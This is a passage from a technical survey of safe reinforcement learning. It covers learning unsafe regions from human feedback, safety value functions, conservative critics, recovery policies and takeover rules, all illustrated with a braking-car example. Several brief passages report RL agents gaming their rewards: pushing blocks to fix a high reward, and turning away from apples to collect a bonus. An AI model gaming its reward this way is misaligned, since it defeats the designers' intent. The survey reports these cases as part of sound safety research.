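In all of Reddy and colleagues' experiments, a script answered the questions. In the navigation task, a point in a square has to reach a goal near the lower left corner and avoid a trap near the upper right. During training the point starts at the lower left and rarely comes near the trap, but in the test it starts at the upper right. In two comparison methods, the script judged only steps the agent had actually taken. These methods recognised none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed in 75% of test runs.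 ReQueST recognised every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap.

This result shows the value of asking about places the agent has not visited, but it does not test a learned dynamics model, because the researchers wrote the navigation task's dynamics by hand. They also set λ to zero and let each question jump from the starting point to any position in the square, although the real agent could move only 0.01 per step. When the agent started from the same corner in training and test, ReQueST did no better than the comparison methods.

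The driving game, Car Racing, did require a learned model. ReQueST's agent reached a reward of nearly 1,700, while the comparison agents stayed below 1,000. Here the questions worked best when they followed the dynamics model exactly. When they could depart from it, the clips became incomprehensible, even with a large λ. Leaving out the low-reward questions hurt performance most.

### Human raters and a 3D platform

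*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) replaced the script with paid contractors and applied the method to a three-dimensional game. The agent sees small first-person images and has to eat three apples, one behind a gate. In one version the arena has no walls, and falling off the edge is a violation.

Twenty contractors spent eight hours each exploring the arena, with instructions to go everywhere and look at everything from many angles without falling. Their roughly 15,000 runs, each up to 15 seconds long, trained the dynamics model. Judging the simulated clips took far less work. One contractor spent eight hours on 500 clips generated from random actions, and a second round of 200 clips with especially high or low predicted reward took two hours.

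The contractors drew a curve under each clip, instead of choosing labels, to show how well the agent was doing at every moment. The curve rose as the agent approached an apple and had to drop to its lowest value as soon as the agent came close to the edge. The contractors therefore marked a margin around the unsafe set as well as the falls.

ReQueST's agent ate two of the three apples on average. A model-free agent that received the true rewards ate all three, but it fell off the edge more than 900 times while learning. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all by contractors recording their runs. Rahtz and colleagues had not tried hard to prevent these falls and expect that more careful contractors could bring the number close to zero.

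They also tested whether the dynamics model had to be trained on falls. They deleted every run that contained a violation, retrained the model and collected new curves. The agent's safety did not change significantly. The remaining runs still showed the edge from nearby, which was enough for the contractors to mark the danger.

In another version of the game, the distance between two red blocks determines the reward the agent receives, and touching them is a violation. The model-free agent pushed the blocks apart, which fixed its reward at a high level, and barely learned to eat apples. ReQueST's agent got its reward from the contractors' curves, so moving the blocks did not increase its reward. It was the only agent that could do the task, although it still touched the blocks, especially in small arenas where they were hard to avoid.

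One hand-written part of the reward caused trouble. The curves measured closeness to an apple, so the best policy would have been to stand in front of one forever. To prevent this, the researchers added a bonus for a sudden drop from high to low predicted reward, which normally means that the agent has eaten an apple. The agent sometimes collected the bonus by walking up to an apple and turning sharply away. This trick could not show up in the high-reward clips, because the program generated them without the bonus.

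### Adding a reason to a preference

In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) object to how long ReQueST takes to generate questions. Each 50-step clip took over three minutes on their computers, so the person waited about four hours for the 75 clips for their best ReQueST model. In their own method, DROPJ, a person drives inside the learned simulator instead. For Car Racing, ten runs, including deliberate trips onto the grass, provided enough material and took about five minutes of driving.

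The program cuts these runs into short clips and shows them in pairs. In ordinary preference learning, the person only says which clip is better. The label μ is 1 for the first clip, 0 for the second and 0.5 for a tie. If R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards of the clips, the reward model predicts a preference for the first with probability

$$P = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}},$$

and training moves P towards μ. But the label is 1 both when the other clip shows a car leaving the road and when it shows a car driving slightly more slowly. DROPJ distinguishes these cases by asking for a *justification*, which here means asking first whether each clip is safe:

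| First clip | Second clip | Preferred clip | Label μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe | unsafe | not asked | 1 |
| unsafe | safe | not asked | 0 |
| unsafe | unsafe | not asked | 0.5 |
| safe | safe | first | 0.75 |
| safe | safe | second | 0.25 |
| safe | safe | neither | 0.5 |

By the formula for P, a prediction matches its label μ exactly when R₁ − R₂ = ln(μ/(1 − μ)). For a label of 0.75, this difference is about 1.1, so training stops widening the gap between the two clips there. No finite difference is large enough to match a label of 1, so training keeps widening the gap, and staying on the road can outweigh any advantage in speed.

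Kazantzidis and colleagues present a theorem that such reward models prioritize safety. Their proof shows that safety labels affect training more than other labels while the model is still uncertain, but it does not limit how often the agent will commit a violation. The labels also lose some information, since a pair of unsafe clips gets the same label, 0.5, as a pair of equally good ones.

Asking for justifications added little work. A question with a justification took 7.9 seconds on average, compared with 7.4 seconds for a preference with ties allowed, and 500 questions took about 66 minutes. In tests over ten runs, the agent trained with justifications drove on the grass significantly less than agents trained with preferences alone. It slowed down in bends and earned less reward than the agent trained on preferences with ties. An agent trained on a second person's answers never touched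 the grass in its test runs.

A model-free agent trained in the game itself spent about 50,000 steps on the grass while learning. All the methods that used the learned simulator had zero training violations, because no agent acted outside the simulator until training was over. This result does not depend on how good the reward model is.

Violations at deployment depend on the label weights. In a harder version of the task with potholes and other cars, each hazard has its own weight, and the most serious hazard in a pair determines the label. None of the reported settings eliminated all three kinds of violation. Lowering the weights for potholes and cars from 1 to 0.98 nearly eliminated driving on the grass but led to more contact with potholes and cars. Lowering only the weight for grass had the opposite effect. A change of 0.02 may matter this much because it replaces an unlimited reward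 gap with one of about 3.9. The hazards also affect each other, since a collision can push the car into a pothole.

### When the simulator is wrong about danger

The person can recognise a crash in a simulated clip, but the dynamics model has to predict correctly which actions lead to one. Suppose the recordings of the car and the wall show braking only at low speeds, and the model wrongly predicts that braking from 4 m/s slows the car by 2 m/s in the first second. From (6, 4), the simulated car then stops 3 m from the wall, while the real car crashes. A person who watches the clip will call it safe, which is true of the simulated car but not of the real one.

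Asking more questions would not correct this error. The disagreement score compares the reward networks, so it stays low when they all predict similar rewards for a clip that could never happen. The agent also plans with the same dynamics model after deployment, so it would still predict that it can stop in time. Raising λ keeps questions close to the recorded data, where the model is more reliable, but it also keeps them away from unrecorded dangers.

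The experiments contain milder versions of the problem. In the game with the red blocks, the dynamics model put blocks in arbitrary places if none were visible in the first image, so Rahtz and colleagues had the agent start where it could see them. Apples also flickered in and out of view, and long clips sometimes became a jumble of colours. When a clip was too blurred to judge, the contractors had instructions to draw a zero, the value for an ordinary, harmless view. A danger that the model could not render clearly would therefore count as harmless. Kazantzidis and colleagues let the person skip unclear clips, which avoids a false label but leaves a gap in the data. They attribute some of the remaining contact with grass to poor simulation of the kerb, the boundary of the unsafe set.

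A crude simulator can be enough when the danger is easy to see. Kazantzidis and colleagues cut the recordings for Car Racing from 600 to 25, after which the simulator could barely reproduce bends. The agent trained with justifications lost little performance or safety, though with 10 recordings it could hardly drive. It also coped when the researchers changed the colour of either the road or the grass, but did much worse when they changed both. The reward model had probably learned to reward grey and penalise green, and few hazards outside a game can be identified so reliably by colour.

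Some dangers also give no visible warning. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where almost nothing lies between a safe grip and a broken cup. They suggest recording the robot as it drops plastic cups and hoping that the model generalises. Each method depends on someone having collected suitable data beforehand:

| Source | Where the starting data came from | Danger in the data |
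|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues, navigation | No recordings for the dynamics, which the researchers wrote by hand | Questions could place the agent in the trap |
| Reddy and colleagues, Car Racing | Random driving | Possible, because nothing kept the car on the road |
| Rahtz and colleagues | Contractors told to explore safely | Views from near the edge or blocks, and some accidental violations |
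| Kazantzidis and colleagues | 600 to 800 runs played by the researchers | Some deliberate violations, standing in for past failures or controlled tests |

Reddy and colleagues argue that one dynamics model can serve many later tasks, so the harm done while recording can be spread over all of them. They also suggest using safe demonstrations by experts. But Rahtz and colleagues note that only a few people can safely fly a helicopter, for example, so twenty contractors could not share the work. In counting training violations, Rahtz and colleagues include those by the people who recorded the data, while Kazantzidis and colleagues, who report zero, do not.

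A learned simulator could also, in principle, allow a full safety test before deployment. Rahtz and colleagues could not use theirs this way because it did not stay coherent for a whole run or match the game closely enough. They instead chose their reward model's settings by how well the agent performed in the game itself, and acknowledge that this would not be possible in a real-world application. Their count of training violations excludes any that occurred during those trials.

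## Training a policy that optimises only for safety

Once people have declared an unsafe set, the agent needs a controller that can keep it out. The car can simply always brake, but other machines have no such rule. A drone that switches off its rotors falls, and a two-legged robot has to keep correcting its balance just to stand still. Most methods therefore train the conservative policy by reinforcement learning too, with an objective that covers only safety.

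### Three meanings of "conservative"

Researchers use "conservative" for three different properties. In one sense, a policy is conservative if its training ignores the task reward. For example, the always-brake policy brakes 100 m from the wall just as it does at 7 m, because its objective doesn't reward parking.

A risk estimate is conservative if it overstates the danger. A safety critic that estimates an 8% chance of a crash when the true chance is 2% will block some harmless actions, but it is less likely to allow a dangerous one.

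A plan is conservative if it assumes the worst dynamics. Suppose the road is icy and the car may slide up to one extra metre in every second it moves. On a dry road, braking from 4 m/s takes 6 m, and the car moves for three seconds before it stops. In the worst case on ice it therefore needs 9 m, so the recoverable states at that speed begin at 10 m instead of 7 m.

One property does not guarantee the others. A policy trained only for safety can still underestimate the risk in situations it rarely encountered in training. Similarly, a critic that overestimates risk can be used to supervise a policy trained only to maximise reward.

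### Counting crashes or measuring the closest approach

A safety objective can count violations, estimate the chance of at least one, or record how close the agent came to the unsafe set. Suppose the car is 15 m from the wall at 4 m/s on a dry road:

| Policy | Expected number of crashes | Probability of a crash | Smallest margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake at once | 0 | 0% | 9 m |
| Coast for two seconds, then brake | 0 | 0% | 1 m |
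| Coast for three seconds, then brake | 1 | 100% | −3 m |

In the last row, the margin measures how far past the wall the car would have travelled, which roughly indicates how hard it hits.

As before, the expected number of crashes equals the probability of a crash when a crash ends the run. If the car can bump a soft barrier several times, the two measures can rank policies differently. A policy that always bumps the barrier once averages 1 bump per run, with a 100% probability of bumping it. A policy that misses the barrier 60% of the time and otherwise bumps it three times averages 1.2 bumps, with a 40% probability. The first policy is therefore safer by expected number but less safe by probability.

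The smallest margin distinguishes braking at once from braking at the last moment, which the other two measures can't do because both policies avoid the wall. It also gives the agent something to learn from before its first crash. From (6, 4), where a crash is certain, an agent that minimises the chance of crashing has no reason to brake, but one that maximises the smallest margin still brakes and reaches the wall at 1 m/s.

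Reinforcement learning normally adds rewards up, so a designer might simply pay out the margin as a reward every second. This can teach the agent to commit a violation. Suppose a flower bed 2 m deep replaces the wall, with open road behind it, and the car stands 1 m in front of it. The margin is the distance to the edge of the bed, with a minus sign inside it:

| Behaviour over ten seconds | Margin in each second (m) | Sum | Minimum |
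|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Drive across at 1 m/s | 0, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 27 | −1 |

Driving over the flowers gets the better sum because the comfortable seconds afterwards make up for the bad ones. A minimum doesn't have this problem, since nothing that happens later can raise it. Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025) decided against a sum of costs for this reason in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*.

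Some summed objectives are still suitable. If safe steps earn zero reward and unsafe steps are penalised, as in a count of violations, safe steps cannot offset unsafe ones. *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also constructs a cost that accumulates over time and recovers exactly the states from which a system can reach a given region.

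### The safety Bellman equation

The smallest future margin has its own version of the value function. If s′ is the state that follows action a in state s, then

$$V(s) = \min\Big\{\, h(s),\ \max_{a} V(s') \Big\}.$$

The smallest margin from now on is either the current margin or a later one, and the agent can influence only the later ones. The best policy picks the action that leads to the highest value, and a state is recoverable if its value is positive. Hans and colleagues' equation for the gas turbine has the same structure but uses rewards instead of margins.

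A program can solve the equation by starting with V = h and applying the right-hand side again and again. For the car, h is the distance to the wall:

| State | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 4) | 7 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| (4, 3) | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| (2, 2) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (6, 4) | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| (3, 3) | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 2) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

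From (7, 4), braking leads to (4, 3), coasting to (3, 4) and accelerating to (2, 5). The highest of their starting values is 4, which is less than 7, so the value of (7, 4) after round 1 is 4. In round 2, it falls to 2, the new value of (4, 3). It settles at 1, the distance left when a car braking from (7, 4) stops. The value of (6, 4) reaches zero in round 3, the same round in which the backward recursion marked that state as lost. The values also measure how much room is left, which the recursion does not.

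The starting values matter. Suppose a program starts with −100 in every state. The smaller of h(s) and −100 is −100, so these values already satisfy the equation, and no number of rounds will correct them. A neural network starts with arbitrary values, so it could get stuck in a similar way. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, introduced a discounted version that avoids this:

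$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \min\Big\{\, h(s),\ \max_{a} V(s') \Big\}$$

One interpretation of the discount factor γ is that the run ends now with probability 1 − γ, in which case only the current margin counts. With this discount, each round multiplies the largest error by γ or less, a property called contraction. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) proves this for the value of a fixed policy, and *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) gives a corresponding theorem for the best policy. With γ = 0.99, an initial error of 100 falls below 0.1 within about 690 rounds, whatever the starting values.

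But discounting also changes the solution:

| State | Can the car still stop? | No discount | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | yes | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (7, 4) | yes | 1 | 1.10 | 1.95 |
| (6, 4) | no | 0 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| (10, 5) | no | 0 | 0.20 | 1.86 |

The discounted values are too high when the car is moving fast because they give some weight to its large current margin. With γ = 0.9, the lost state (10, 5) scores higher than (1, 1), from which the car stops easily, so no threshold can separate lost states from safe ones. With γ = 0.99, a threshold of 0.5 correctly separates the four states in the table.

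Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is the branch of control theory that computes recoverable sets. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the most common discounted form as a good approximation, not an exact solution. The approximation improves as γ approaches 1, but errors then shrink more slowly. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proposes a different discounted equation that keeps the boundary of the recoverable set correct, and reports close agreement with exact solutions in numerical experiments.

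### When chance decides what happens next

With random transitions, V(s′) is usually an average over the possible next states, so good outcomes can again offset bad ones. Suppose a manoeuvre ends 5 m short of the wall nine times in ten and 3 m past it otherwise. The average margin is 4.2 m, so a critic that learns averages would rate the manoeuvre safe.

Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues train their critics to predict the whole range of outcomes, but use only the average of the worst 10%. For this manoeuvre, that average is −3 m. If the car overshot only one time in twenty, half of the worst 10% would be good outcomes, and their average would be +1 m. The percentage the designer chooses therefore determines which risks the critic can detect.

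Planning for the worst dynamics removes the average. Rao and colleagues imagine an opponent who sees the agent's action and then picks the most harmful disturbance w. In the safety Bellman equation, max over a of V(s′) becomes

$$\max_{a} \min_{w} V(s').$$

On the icy road, the opponent adds a metre of sliding every second, and the undiscounted value of (7, 4) falls from 1 to −2. This is useful only if the opponent has limits. Without them, every moving car would count as lost, as it does under the strictest definition for the wet road.

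Rao and colleagues also question whether the conservative policy should be separate. A task policy trained without safety information repeatedly approaches the boundary, so a separate safety controller has to intervene abruptly and often. They instead train one policy on a value function that combines task reward with the smallest future margin. In simulated control tasks, the final policies committed almost no violations, but this result does not cover violations during training.

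### Critics that overstate risk

A critic trained on recorded data is least reliable for actions that rarely occur in the records. Bharadhwaj and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, deal with this by pushing up the estimated risk of such actions. Their critic Q(s, a) estimates the chance of a future violation. Training minimises its ordinary prediction error plus an extra term:

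$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \text{records}}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \text{policy}}[Q(s,a)]\Big)$$

The critic can reduce this term by giving higher risks to actions the current policy prefers and lower risks to actions that are common in the records. If the prediction error is half the squared difference from a target, and every state and action has its own entry in a table, setting the derivative to zero gives

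$$Q(s,a) = \text{target} + \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\beta(a \mid s)} - 1\right),$$

where π is the policy's probability of choosing the action and β is the action's share in the records. For example, take α = 0.05 and a target of 10% for every action:

| Action | Share in the records | Policy's probability | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| accelerate | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| coast | 20% | 20% | 10% |
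| brake | 60% | 20% | 6.7% |

The term raises the average estimated risk of the actions the policy takes, here from 10% to about 15%, even though the estimate for braking falls. The increase grows as the policy moves further from the recorded behaviour. If an action never occurs in the records, no data counteracts the rise in its estimate.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues use the critic to reject risky actions that the task policy proposes. Their method overestimates risk but has no separate policy trained only for safety.

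### Giving the policy somewhere to go

Avoiding the unsafe set is a task with no endpoint. Many methods make it easier to learn by training the conservative policy to reach a core of states in which the agent is safe by a comfortable margin. For the car, the core could be every state in which it stands still more than a metre from the wall. These states are truly safe, so once the car reaches one, the task policy can take over again and explore.

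In an early version, the policy had to find the core by itself. In *Protective Policy Transfer*, Yu, Liu and Turk (2020) wanted to transfer walking skills from one simulator to another, or to a robot with weaker motors on steps, with few falls. They trained a task policy to walk and a *protective policy*, their name for a conservative policy, to stay upright. The protective policy received a constant reward for every time step before a fall. Smaller reward terms depended on the size of its movements and penalised behaviour that worked against the task, such as walking backwards. The protective policy often learned to bring the robot into a stable pose, such as standing upright.

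The method assumes that the protective policy copes with unfamiliar conditions better than the task policy. Yu and colleagues tested this on three simulated robots. In the new conditions, the task policies kept the robots safe for 15% to 30% of the maximum run length on average. The protective policies kept two of the robots safe for 97% and 100% of it, but the one-legged hopper for only 75%. They probably do better because standing upright depends less on the exact physics than walking does. The researchers warn that the assumption may fail for other kinds of tasks. Where it holds, their procedure for adjusting the takeover rule to the new conditions needs at most two unsafe trials.

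### A policy that counts the steps to safety

Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues define the core explicitly. In two simulated systems, they study an agent that must learn to reach any position a user might name. One system is a cart with a balancing pole, which must stay within 2.4 m of the centre of its track and keep the pole within about 23° of upright. The other is a Skydio X2 drone, which must stay inside a box and tilt no more than 30°. Acting randomly or doing almost nothing leads to failure in both systems, so neither has an emergency stop.

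In the first phase, a *safety policy* practises in simulation. The researchers can start it in any state, including dangerous ones. It receives a reward of 1 for every step in the core and 0 elsewhere. For the cart, the core contains the states in which the cart is at least 0.2 m from either end of the track, the pole is nearly upright and everything is almost still. If the policy needs T steps to reach the core and then stays there, its return is

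$$\frac{\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}.$$

A program can therefore calculate T from the predicted return. With γ = 0.99, a return of 74 means about 30 steps and a return of 49.5 means about 70.

The predicted time to safety is unreliable near irrecoverable states. The true time jumps from finite to infinite where recovery becomes impossible, but a neural network produces smooth outputs and can't represent the jump. It might predict 60 steps for a state from which the agent will never return. The researchers therefore add a second set of critics, trained with the discounted safety Bellman equation, to predict the safety margin, which is how close the agent will come to failure. This margin changes gradually from state to state, so a network can learn it more easily. The safety policy maximises the predicted return and the predicted margin together, with a fixed weight between them. Learning became too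 unstable when the researchers let the weight vary during training.

In the second phase, the safety policy stays fixed and a new task policy learns to reach the goals. The safety policy takes over when the predicted time to the core becomes too long or the predicted margin too small, by a rule that belongs to the next section. The phases had the following lengths:

| | Cart | Drone |
|---|---|---|
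| Steps of safety pretraining | 2 million | 2.5 million |
| Steps of task learning | 500,000 | 1 million |
| Runs | 12 | 9 |
| Most violations in any run | 27 | 7 |

With the safety policy, the cart had far fewer violations than an ordinary agent, and some runs had none. These counts cover only the second phase, because violations were allowed while the safety policy was being trained. The cart also reached fewer of its goals than the ordinary agent, a drawback discussed in a later section.

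For the cart, the best variant used the second set of critics both to train the safety policy and to decide when that policy should take over, but for the drone, violations were rarest when these critics only helped with the takeover decision. Basing that decision on the predicted margin alone had catastrophic results on the cart, so the margin could not replace the step count.

### A certified core and a learned way back

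The safety policy for the cart and the drone had no proof that it would work. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) presents PS2-RL, a method that proves safety for a small core set of states and uses a learned policy only to reach that set.

The core, which the researchers call the *base set*, surrounds an equilibrium point. They prove that a simple linear controller can keep the system inside this set forever. For the car, the base set could be all states in which it stands still short of the wall, and the controller would keep its speed at zero. Such proofs are feasible for a small region but often intractable for the whole recoverable set of a system with many variables.

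A *safe-arrival policy* then learns to reach the base set from as many states as possible. Its value function is

$$Q(s,a) = b(s) + \beta\, c(s)\, Q(s', \pi(s')),$$

where b is 1 in the base set and 0 elsewhere, c is 1 in states that are neither in the base set nor unsafe, β is a discount factor and π is the safe-arrival policy. The value is β^N if the policy reaches the base set safely in N steps, and zero if it fails. With β = 0.9, a car at (20, 4) that brakes at once stops after four seconds and has a value of 0.66. If it coasts for a second first, the value is 0.59. From (6, 4), the value is zero whatever the car does. The policy thus learns to avoid failure and, where it can, to arrive quickly. It gets no credit for keeping a wide margin.

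The third component is a check during operation. At each step, a program simulates a T-second rescue from the current state and works out which actions would keep a successful rescue available. If the task policy proposes any other action, the last layer of its network replaces it with the nearest permitted one. Nobody has to certify the safe-arrival policy, because the program tests the rescue in simulation. If the safe-arrival policy is bad at rescuing the system from some state, the program keeps the system out of that state.

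A weak rescue policy or a short time limit therefore restricts what the agent can do without making it less safe. With a limit of three seconds, for example, a car travelling at 4 m/s, 100 m from the wall, is outside the protected set because it needs four seconds to stop. A longer limit enlarges the set but gives the program more constraints to solve at every step.

Yun and colleagues tested the method on two simulated systems, each with a target path designed to leave the safe region. In the first, a simple vehicle follows a path that swings 2.5 m to either side of a lane, but the vehicle may move only 1.8 m from the centre. On the researchers' measure, the share of states with a successful rescue was 0.23 under a hand-designed rescue policy and 0.33 under the learned policy. With a longer time limit, the learned recoverable set covered 98% of the largest possible one when the two were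 compared at a single speed.

In the second test, a drone described by ten variables tries to fly a vertical loop that rises 0.5 m above a permitted ceiling of 3 m. The learned rescue succeeded from 84% of the states relevant to the task, compared with 60% for the hand-designed one. Near the ceiling, it succeeded from 69% of states, compared with 36%. The researchers trained ten policies for each system and tested each policy in 1,000 runs, with no violations in any of the 20,000 runs. The larger protected set also let the drone stay closer to its path, with a typical position error of 0.59 m instead of 1.34 m.

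The checking layer kept the drone safe whatever the task policy proposed, so the guarantee also covers an untrained policy. When the researchers removed the layer after training, every run violated the ceiling.

This guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The system must start in a state from which the rescue works. Its dynamics must be deterministic and known, either as equations of a certain form or as a simulator that lets a program calculate derivatives. Yun and colleagues leave uncertain dynamics, constraints based on camera images and tests on real hardware to future work.

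### Learning from an adversary

A safety policy can also learn from a policy trained to cause safety violations. *Adversarial Behavior Exclusion for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rahman, Liu and Alqahtani, 2023) describes a method called AdvEx-RL, which first trains an adversary by ordinary reinforcement learning, with violations as its reward, until it becomes an expert at causing them. The method then trains a safety policy to behave as differently from the adversary as possible. It measures the difference by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is large when one policy often takes actions that the other almost never takes.

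A policy can differ from the adversary and still be unsafe. At (4, 3), for example, the adversary accelerates into the wall. Coasting and braking may be equally unlike the adversary's action, but coasting also hits the wall. Rahman and colleagues therefore add a second term that rewards the safety policy for moving to states where the expected damage from the adversary is lower.

The adversary's critic also serves as the measure of danger. This measure is pessimistic because it treats the adversary as the driver from now on. It measures how soon an adversary could cause a crash, so it can't distinguish states where a careful driver could prevent one from states where no driver could. For example, an accelerating car hits the wall within two seconds from both (4, 1) and (6, 4), so the critic gives them the same value, even though (4, 1) is truly safe and a crash is unavoidable from (6, 4).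 The method's theory avoids this problem by assuming that every state has at least one action that leads to a safe state, which rules out irrecoverable states. It also assumes that the adversary is optimal and has explored enough. If the adversary overlooks a way to crash, the safety policy is not trained to avoid it.

Rahman and colleagues tested AdvEx-RL in navigation tasks by replacing some of the agent's actions with random or hostile ones. Without this interference, the seven comparison methods were also safe. As the interference increased, most of them deteriorated, while AdvEx-RL kept a safety score above 75%. The abstract gives this figure as an average, but the results section gives it as a minimum. The score measures how much of the maximum run length passes before a violation, so an agent that crashed three quarters of the way through every run would also score 75%.

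### Where the practice comes from, and what it leaves out

A conservative policy has to learn about danger either from its own experience or from someone else's. A simulator is the most convenient place to gain that experience, because simulated crashes cause no damage and practice can begin in any state. In AdvEx-RL, an adversary deliberately produces the failures.

Without a simulator, the policy can learn from recorded data. Recovery RL, a 2021 method, learns its recovery policy from data collected under human supervision, and Rahman and colleagues note that its performance depends heavily on those data. The simplest option is a hand-coded manoeuvre that needs no data, such as braking or the fuel rule in the turbine experiment. That rule recovered better than the learned policy, but in the drone experiment of Yun and colleagues, the learned policy recovered from more states than the hand-designed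 one after 40 minutes of training with an exact model.

Whatever the source, the policy is unreliable in states that its training did not cover. Suppose a conservative policy for the car has been trained only at speeds of up to 3 m/s, and it takes over after the task policy reaches (12, 5). Braking immediately would stop the car 2 m from the wall. But if the conservative policy, which has not been trained at this speed, waits one second before braking, the car reaches (7, 5) and can no longer stop in time.

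Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues found this pattern in their failures. With their preferred settings, the safety policy was in control every time the cart experiment ended in a violation. In a typical case, the critics' estimates had diverged sharply beforehand, which suggests that their training data contained few similar states. The number of violations also depended on chance in pretraining. One safety policy allowed no violations in three runs of task learning, while another, trained the same way from a different random start, allowed more than 25 in its worst run.

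More training of the same kind may not close the gap, because a good safety policy heads straight for the core and so visits few of the states that an ambitious task policy will reach. Yu and colleagues addressed this by running the task policy with added noise and starting the safety policy's training episodes from the states it visited. Rahman and colleagues also started training episodes from states reached by the adversary, the task policy or random actions.

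Both solutions work best once the task policy has finished training. Until then, its behaviour changes with every update, so it can reach states that nobody could have recorded in advance. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues suggest continuing to train the safety policy during this phase and treating disagreement between critics as a warning. The simulated rescue in PS2-RL can detect a state not covered in training before the system enters it, but only if the simulation is accurate for that state.

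## Deciding when the conservative policy takes over

A car that always brakes can stop from (7, 4) but not from (6, 4), so the conservative policy must take over before the car reaches (6, 4). If it takes over too early, the task policy gets little practice. The takeover rule determines which policy has control at each step.

### One step of the loop

Most methods in this family run some version of this loop:

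```
s = current state
repeat:
    a = the task policy's proposal in state s
    predict what would follow from taking a in s
    if the prediction passes the test:
        u = a
    else:
        u = the conservative policy's action in state s
    execute u; observe the reward, the next state s' and any violation
    train the task policy on this step
    train the conservative policy and the test on this step
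    s = s'
```

Some methods skip the second training line because they fix the conservative policy and the test in advance.

Suppose the car is 12 m from the wall at 4 m/s on a dry road. The conservative policy always brakes, and the test asks whether the car could still stop after the proposed action:

| Proposal | Next state | Distance needed there | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| accelerate | (7, 5) | more than 10 m | brakes instead and reaches (9, 3) |
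| coast | (8, 4) | more than 6 m | coasts |
| brake | (9, 3) | more than 3 m | brakes |

### Why an exact test is enough

If the test is exact, the loop keeps the agent safe forever, however bad the task policy is. Call a state *protected* if the conservative policy, acting alone from there, would never enter the unsafe set. Suppose the agent starts in a protected state, and the test passes an action only if every state it could lead to is protected. By definition, the conservative policy's actions from a protected state also lead only to protected states. The next state is therefore protected whichever policy acts, so by induction the agent always stays in protected states, none of which is unsafe.

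The argument holds for any task policy, including an untrained one that acts at random. It also holds when the conservative policy is not the best possible, but a weaker one protects fewer states.

A learned test no longer guarantees that every action it allows leads to a protected state. If it allows the car to accelerate even once at (12, 4), the car reaches (7, 5), where no later takeover can prevent a crash. Even rare mistakes make a crash likely over a long training run.

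A conservative policy that keeps learning causes another problem. An update might make the policy worse in the agent's current state, so that it can no longer rescue the agent from there, even though the state was protected when the test allowed the action.

### Four places to draw the line

Takeover rules differ in what they test. The table applies four of them to the car on a dry road, with exact risk estimates and a tolerance of 5 percentage points:

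| When the conservative policy takes over | Coasting at (12, 4) | Accelerating at (6, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| The current state is not truly safe | takes over | takes over |
| The action's risk is above 5% | allows it | takes over |
| The action's risk is more than 5 points above the conservative policy's | allows it | allows it |
| A calculation with the known dynamics shows that the car could no longer stop | allows it | takes over |

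The rule based on truly safe states is simple because it ignores the proposed action, but it takes control even from a task policy that would have acted correctly. For example, a car at rest 4 m from the wall can park at 1 m in four seconds under a rule that checks each action, but needs six if the conservative policy acts in every marginally safe state, because it then has to stop at 3 m and again at 2 m.

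If the dynamics are known, a calculation gives the exact test that the induction needs. PS2-RL, from the previous section, does this calculation by simulating a rescue at every step. The two risk-based rules suit agents that have to learn the dynamics.

### Recovery RL and the risk threshold

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, trained a safety critic to estimate the discounted probability of a future violation:

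$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a) = c(s) + (1-c(s))\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s',a')\big],$$

where c is 1 in the unsafe set and 0 elsewhere. If the critic's value for the proposed action exceeds a threshold, a recovery policy acts instead, which learns to choose actions with low values.

The discount factor affects how early the takeover happens. Accelerating at (12, 4) makes the car hit the wall three seconds later, even if it then brakes. With γ_risk = 0.9, the value of accelerating is 0.73, and a threshold of 0.2 blocks it. With γ_risk = 0.5, the value is 0.125, and the same threshold allows it even though the crash is certain. Thananjeyan and colleagues found that a higher discount factor extends the warning further from obstacles, but that setting it too high makes safe and unsafe states hard to tell apart.

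The critic and the recovery policy first learn from recorded violations that the researchers produced on purpose. In the navigation tasks, for example, they placed the agent in different parts of the environment and steered it towards the nearest obstacle. The critic and recovery policy then continue to learn alongside the task policy.

The researchers tested Recovery RL in six simulated tasks and on a da Vinci surgical robot, which had to use camera images to reach a target without touching obstacles. They scored each method by its number of successes plus one, divided by its number of violations plus one. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method in simulation and 3 times higher on the robot. They ran each method three times on the robot. When violations are rare, a single violation can change this score greatly. An agent with 100 successes scores 101 with no violations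 and 50.5 with one.

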